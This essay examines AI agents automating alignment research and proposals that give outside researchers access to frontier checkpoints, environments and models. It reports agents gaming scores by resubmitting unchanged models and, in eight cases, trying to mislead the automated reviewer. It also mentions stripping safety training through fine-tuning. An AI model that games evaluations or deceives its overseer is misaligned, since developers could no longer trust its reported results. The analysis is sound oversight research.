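Developers could soon run many more studies by giving the work to AI agents. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, tested this on ten problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open-weight model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours in total, and could read the other four agents' findings.

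The score came from three to five public benchmarks per problem. On each, the evaluator measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

It combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. The rules forbade the agents from copying answers from a stronger model or training on benchmark data, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

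For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

However, the people were at a serious disadvantage because they submitted each idea once, without seeing how it scored. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources.

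Anthropic's summary makes the difference between the agents and human researchers look larger than it is. For deception, its chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's methods. Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

The experiment also needed monitoring for cheating, which a review of all 1,601 attempts found in 39. Mostly, agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to cheat could be harder to catch.

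Outsiders could do most of this work. The models being trained had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and Anthropic has released the code. At about $4 per agent per hour, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 in API charges, roughly the size of a typical grant of credits. GPUs cost extra. The code is also public for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. For experiments on small models, automation could therefore help outside groups that have ideas but few staff.

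One part of the August study required a developer's access. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

The agent was directly optimizing its score on Petri, the automated audit that produced both figures, so the result may overstate how close it came to Anthropic's own training. Anthropic also says the new data is about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but outsiders can't check this because they don't know what that procedure involves. The team didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive RL on other tasks, so it is unclear whether the method would work for an agent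 with most of its RL still to come.

Automation is therefore likely to widen the access gap in research on frontier training. Outside researchers can use the same agent as a developer, but without the developer's checkpoint they have no comparable model for it to train. Developers may also have better agents, since the models that were speeding up Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 were not yet public.

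Faster research won't necessarily fill the gaps in the literature, either. The agents needed existing benchmarks to score their work and relied heavily on published methods. On flattery, 98% of their proposals used variants of one known technique. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the version on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, without that qualification. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when agents work for days at a time. Each test would then be slow and expensive, so an agent that needs a hundred attempts to find a good method would progress much more slowly, even with a developer's resources.

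## Proposals for wider research access

In the study of automated researchers, an agent could work on a half-trained Opus 4.8 because Anthropic owned the checkpoint and chose to use it. For outsiders to run a similar experiment, a developer would have to share what it now keeps private, or a government would have to require it to. People have proposed both, but mostly for evaluators, who test whether a finished model is dangerous. Researchers who study how training shaped an agent's behavior also need checkpoints, environments and graders, which several of the proposals would not provide.

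### Research APIs

Bucknall and Trager recommended in their 2023 study that developers build "research APIs" for trusted outsiders. Users would see token probabilities and could change how the model picks its next token. They would know which version of the model they were using, how large it was and how the developer had fine-tuned it. Old versions would stay available after new ones came out. Users could also fine-tune the model themselves and compare families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

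With such a service, an outsider could test how a frontier model changes under further training. A model family that includes versions from before and after a training stage would help show what that stage did. But Bucknall and Trager recommend only supervised fine-tuning as a minimum. They list RL and training snapshots as possible kinds of access, but not as core functions. A company could therefore adopt the whole recommendation without letting outsiders run RL or find out when a behaviour appeared during training.

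The nearest commercial equivalent, OpenAI's RL service for o4-mini, has since effectively closed.

Companies worry that users could extract information about their models. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that removed a closed model's safeguards through its fine-tuning API. They add that a provider can detect such an attack on its servers and cut the user off, but can't do so once people have downloaded the weights.

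In a mid-2026 debate on an online forum for AI safety researchers, one participant argued that companies will have to build safer APIs anyway, because they will want to rely less on trusting their own staff. The same participant thought that the risk need not grow much if outsiders with access were, say, a fifth as numerous as employees with access. Suppose the employees together have a 10% chance of causing a serious leak in a year. If outsiders are no riskier than employees, the total becomes

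1 − 0.9^1.2 = 11.9%

If each outsider is five times as risky as an employee, the exponent is 2 and the chance is 19%. The 10% figure is invented, but the comparison shows that limiting the number of outsiders isn't enough without good vetting and an interface that exposes little.

### What the EU Code requires

The main existing rule on outside access is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they meet the duties that the EU's AI Act places on the most advanced general-purpose models. As Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, note, signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Charnock and colleagues set out the more specific terms:

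- For monitoring after release, signatories give outside evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, along with its chains of thought (Measure 3.5).
- Evaluators assess how well the safeguards work, including under attack (Appendix 3.3).
- Where the risk and the type of test call for it, evaluators receive the system prompt, the specification of how the model should behave, training data, test sets and past results (Appendix 3.4).
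- At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations (Appendix 3.4).

The Code requires "appropriate" access and gives three standards for judging it: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. It doesn't specify which kinds of access meet each standard. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels to fill this gap. Each level includes everything in the one before.

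| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting before release, checkpoints, a version without harmlessness training, raw chain of thought, filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning, token probabilities, choice of sampling method, responses of the filters | Settings for tools and sampling, methods of internal evaluations | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
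| AL3 | Internal activity, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of datasets, design of the scaffold, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. They think companies could offer AL2 today. In January 2026, however, they knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed model, and companies were not meeting the time requirement for AL1. For example, outsiders had a week or less to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

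The match between the levels and the Code is their own interpretation, and it is generous in inferring from Measure 3.5 that signatories probably have to share checkpoints. A version with its safeguards removed is a single model, but a researcher who wants to know when a behaviour appeared needs a series of checkpoints from the same training run.

The Code and the levels both concern evaluating models for serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, so they may not cover research on training at all. A signatory could grant AL3 to a finished model and still keep every environment, grader and rollout private. An evaluator could argue that RL environments count as training data, or that nobody can judge the risk of losing control of an agent without knowing what its training rewarded. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither document settles them. An academic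 who only wants to know why a model edits tests has an even weaker claim to access.

### A matrix of security risks

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts. Their Access–Risk Matrix covers evaluators of closed models and rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access helps significantly, and low if it helps only indirectly. The table shows the ratings most relevant to research into training.

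| Access | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of the company's methods | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting and outputs | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | High |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | High |

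Researchers who study training mainly need to change weights and see training data, and both kinds of access get high risk ratings. Hurel and colleagues call the ability to change internals the riskiest kind of access overall. The full matrix has a row for "environment and scaffolding", which covers the tools and network connections around the model, not the tasks used in RL. Like the EU Code, the matrix has no separate category for RL environments and graders.

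The ratings are less of an obstacle than they appear. Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Tampering is dangerous mainly if the altered model goes into use. If an outsider retrains a separate copy that the developer then deletes, the product doesn't change. The paper also recommends controls for such work, including sandboxed fine-tuning, session logs, credentials that expire automatically, and secure systems that block all exports.

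The paper includes one real case in which giving researchers access led to a leak. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outsiders, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is good evidence against handing out copies of secret weights, but access through an API or in a locked room at the company would have avoided it.

Leaks of methods are harder to prevent, because people remember what they have seen. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works with several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Confidentiality agreements reduce this risk, but they can also stop a researcher from publishing an explanation that depends on a confidential method.

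### Releasing checkpoints, environments and rollouts

A developer could avoid choosing among researchers by publishing the materials from a training run. Outsiders could then find out when a behaviour emerged, look for the flaw that rewarded it and train an open model on the same tasks. Even the rollouts alone would help researchers decide which tasks to investigate. For example, if an agent mentions the grader in 40 of 200 rollouts on one task, and 30 of those 40 pass (75%) compared with 80 of the other 160 (50%), it is worth investigating whether RL on that task encouraged the agent to mention the grader.

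Much of this is already public for Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE, which are smaller models, but no such release exists for an agent near the frontier.

The most serious obstacle to wider access is commercial value. Rollouts from a strong agent that include its reasoning give competitors the data they need for distillation. Publishing an environment that a developer bought exclusively ends that exclusivity, and once other developers train on the environment, it becomes useless as a test.

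A developer could reduce these drawbacks by publishing environments after it stops using them, or by letting researchers query the rollouts on its own servers. Old environments would still help explain an old model, though researchers would get the explanation late. For secret data, Charnock and colleagues mention secure enclaves, which are protected computing systems where outsiders can run an analysis without seeing the data. They caution that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations. Searching rollouts for a phrase takes much less computation than training, so researchers could probably start with such searches.

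Toh and Jain oppose the open release of frontier AI systems. Under their scheme, regulators would sort AI systems into three tiers of access. Anyone could use systems in the lowest tier, identified researchers and businesses could use those in the middle tier, and vetted organisations could use those in the highest tier, whose weights nobody could publish. Regulators would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety, then assign it the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates.

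Toh and Jain's scheme would give auditors structured access in both upper tiers, but it could hinder much of the research in the literature. They place safety and alignment research in the middle tier, but an agent that works for long periods with little supervision would tend to move to the highest tier on autonomy alone. The agents that safety researchers most want to train would then become the hardest for them to obtain. Toh and Jain cite work in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 70B for under $200. Outsiders use the same kind of fine-tuning to build model organisms, so restricting the removal of safety training would also restrict this research unless regulators exempt it.

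### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Developers have moved furthest on a proposal to let a few outsiders study the materials inside the company. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The commitment, reproduced in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), covers "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside evaluation.

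Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Tests of the final checkpoint come too late to prevent harm inside the company, and they miss weaknesses in the company's monitoring. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack because those problems arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, though Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself.

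Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can redact narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can object to a redaction in public without revealing what was redacted.

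Anthropic is developing three tiers for its evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The highest tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access.

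Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the architecture is withheld because METR's staff may also work with other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when they really matter, after internal approval. METR's embedded team also can't discuss its work with METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. This protects secrets, but it means the team can't ask most of METR for help with a puzzling result.

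Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it is understaffed, has close social ties to AI companies, and holds only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Gyges says that in accounting, similar personal ties could disqualify an auditor. Amodei instead compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside large banks. Anthropic accepts that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR.

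The terms Anthropic announced in October, a month after Gyges wrote, address part of this criticism. They let a reviewer publish without approval and object publicly to redactions, which can embarrass a company even if the reviewer has no power over it. But redactions can still prevent readers from checking the work, as they did in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. The right to publish is more useful for warning about a problem than for science, where other people need to see the evidence.

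### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo will test whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
- METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest RL run.
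- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

Depending on the task, assessors can use checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and internal documents, and they can talk to the staff responsible. This is the closest to full access that outsiders are publicly known to have come. With checkpoints and training data from the largest RL run, METR could investigate when a behaviour appeared and on which tasks it earned reward. Proving that a task caused the behaviour would still require rerunning the training, which only OpenAI could do.

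Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part, in which six people will work at OpenAI for four months. They will study, among other questions, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their alignment or control. Their time adds up to about 500 working days. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days each, or 18 in total. OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what limited its work, so readers can learn whether a missing answer is due to a lack of access.

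Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups for OpenAI's pilot but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the work as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes that the pilot is a step towards fulfilling the pledge but fears that it is a retreat.

For research on training, a project's scope may matter more than how closely its access resembles an employee's. METR has broader access at Anthropic, but at OpenAI it has a specific assignment to study a large RL run. By December 2026, neither arrangement had produced a public explanation of how a training environment led a frontier agent to misbehave. Both arrangements were weeks or months old, so the lack of one is weak evidence about what they can achieve.

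Publication could still be difficult. CNA reports that, before the October announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose limits on access. Details of an RL environment are likely to cause disputes, because a detail that explains a behaviour can also help a competitor.

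### Pseudo-employees and published policies

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed a more general arrangement in which companies create a class of "pseudo-employees". These researchers would have the laptop, building pass and model access of ordinary staff, but would hold no shares in the company and remain largely separate from it. Unlike an embedded evaluator, who has an assessment to carry out, a pseudo-employee could in principle choose a research question, such as whether removing one group of environments prevents reward hacking. Greenblatt's past access at Anthropic suggests that this arrangement is feasible for at least one trusted person.

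Places for pseudo-employees would be limited. A company with 5,000 staff that let outsiders make up 5% of the total would have room for 250, and each could probably work with only one developer. A person who had seen the training runs of both OpenAI and Anthropic could explain why their models behave differently, but neither company is likely to allow that. Pseudo-employees would also have to sign strict confidentiality agreements. No company has announced a general programme. METR's team at Anthropic comes close to the idea, although its job is risk assessment.

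Without such a programme, outsiders have to negotiate access individually, often through a sympathetic employee. This takes time and favours people with friends at the company. One of the forum essays therefore asks developers to publish access policies that state who can apply, for what, and on which conditions. Companies could still change a policy, but outsiders would see when access was shrinking and could dispute a specific clause. Anthropic's three tiers are a start, but Anthropic chose its evaluators itself.

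A published policy could also make a company less generous, because it would have to defend each decision to everyone it turned down. It might apply a strict, simple rule when case-by-case judgement would have helped an unusual project. The essay acknowledges this and still favours publication. For training research, even a policy that promised little would be useful if it stated clearly whether outsiders could ever request checkpoints, environments or RL on a closed model.

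Outside researchers can try to meet a company's likely conditions for access in advance, for instance by improving their security, but those conditions are hard to predict. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to selected organisations that maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the essay, a small research group would not have qualified even with perfect security.

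### Strong assistants or deeper access

The forum debate began with an argument for "model access parity", meaning a small gap between the models a developer's staff can use and those available to outsiders. The writer wanted outside safety groups to make this a top priority for the following 6 to 12 months, and was mainly concerned with models as research assistants. In one forecast the writer used, the best internal model in February 2029 makes software research 84 times as fast, compared with 9 times for a model three months older and 3.3 times for one six months older. The writer expected these figures to overstate the gap for outsiders, whose work would probably benefit less.

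One commenter agreed that parity mattered but distinguished using a model from studying it. People who study models have a greater need for fine-tuning, access to internals and the ability to write the beginning of the model's answer. The commenter considered this access about as important as having a strong assistant. The writer thought fine-tuning would add little for someone who just wanted help with research, since developers already tune their internal models well, and later explained that the essay was mainly about using models for research help.

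Both are right about different projects. Suppose an assistant can take over a share s of the time a project needs and does that part k times as fast. Then

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

| Share the assistant can take over | Speed-up with an 84-fold assistant | Speed-up with a 9-fold assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 16.3 | 6.4 |

If half the time is spent waiting for training runs, an outsider with the older assistant is only about 10% slower than an insider. If the assistant can do nearly everything, the outsider takes two and a half times as long as the insider. But without checkpoints, a researcher can't find out when an agent learned to cheat, whichever assistant they use and however long they spend.

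Researchers often need access to both strong models and developers' internal materials. METR's investigators at OpenAI, for example, used a strong model to search internal transcripts. For studying how training shapes agents, access to internal materials should come first, since a slower assistant can still help a researcher who has the right materials.

Some participants wanted outside researchers to seek access by showing companies how useful their work is. This is probably the quickest way to get access, but it suits groups whose findings a company welcomes. A group that wants to show that a developer is reckless can't depend on that developer's goodwill. Public rules would protect such a group better, though governments have their own reasons to limit access.

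### A duty to offer the public what employees use

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, made the most radical proposal, which would require a company to offer the public API access to any model that any of its employees could use. He wants to stop companies from secretly using ever stronger models to build the next ones, and to let the public see how those models behave.

A rule about prompting could also help research on training if, read literally, it covered every checkpoint that an employee can run. Outsiders could then give the same test to successive versions during RL and see when a behaviour appeared, as OpenAI and Apollo did with o3, though they still couldn't tell which environments rewarded it. A workable law would have to define "model", and developers would certainly ask for a definition that excludes unfinished models.

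The rule would also give the public access to models before the developer had tested their safeguards. Delaying public access until testing was complete would reduce this danger but restore much of the gap the rule is meant to close. The forum writer thought Kokotajlo's rule, which remains a suggestion, would be better than the present situation but much harder to achieve than access for selected outsiders.

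The US government has recently moved to restrict access, as with the limited preview of GPT-5.6, so even a willing developer can't always share a new model. An exemption for vetted safety researchers would be more realistic than a general right of access, and it would fit the upper tiers of Toh and Jain's scheme. But if the developer or a friendly government agency did the vetting, it could exclude critics.

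### Public computing

With public supercomputers, outside researchers could run more and larger RL experiments on open models and publish the results without a developer's permission. They would still lack access to closed models.

Allen and Taufer write that the new operations centre for the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which San Diego leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, is still defining how the permanent programme will work. A separate US programme, ACCESS, already offers computing time in tiers, from small requests with quick approval to large competitive ones. Its current funding award ends in 2027, so researchers planning long projects don't yet know what will replace it.

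Britain's Isambard has already supported research on agent training, since AISI used it for most of its reward-hacking runs. In the European Union, researchers can apply for time on the EuroHPC supercomputers. The EU has set up "AI factories" around several of these machines, and the factories also serve start-ups and smaller companies. Neither programme is mainly for AI safety, so safety groups have to compete with climate scientists, drug researchers and businesses for computing time.

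The work of applying for grants is itself an obstacle. According to Allen and Taufer, the US National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26%. If every proposal had the same chance, a group would have to write about five to win one grant, up from about four. Allen and Taufer also describe a $293 million federal programme for AI in science whose first deadline came about six weeks after it opened. Universities with staff to prepare bids can meet such a deadline, but two safety researchers with a good idea may not be able to.

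A programme for research on training could require less paperwork and provide more than processor time. It could maintain a shared set of environments and graders and employ engineers to run the training code, so that each group would not need its own. It could also keep the original weights of retired models. Five training runs of GPT-OSS 120B with different random seeds, at 200 steps each, would cost about $30,000 at Tinker's late-2026 prices, a small amount for a national programme.
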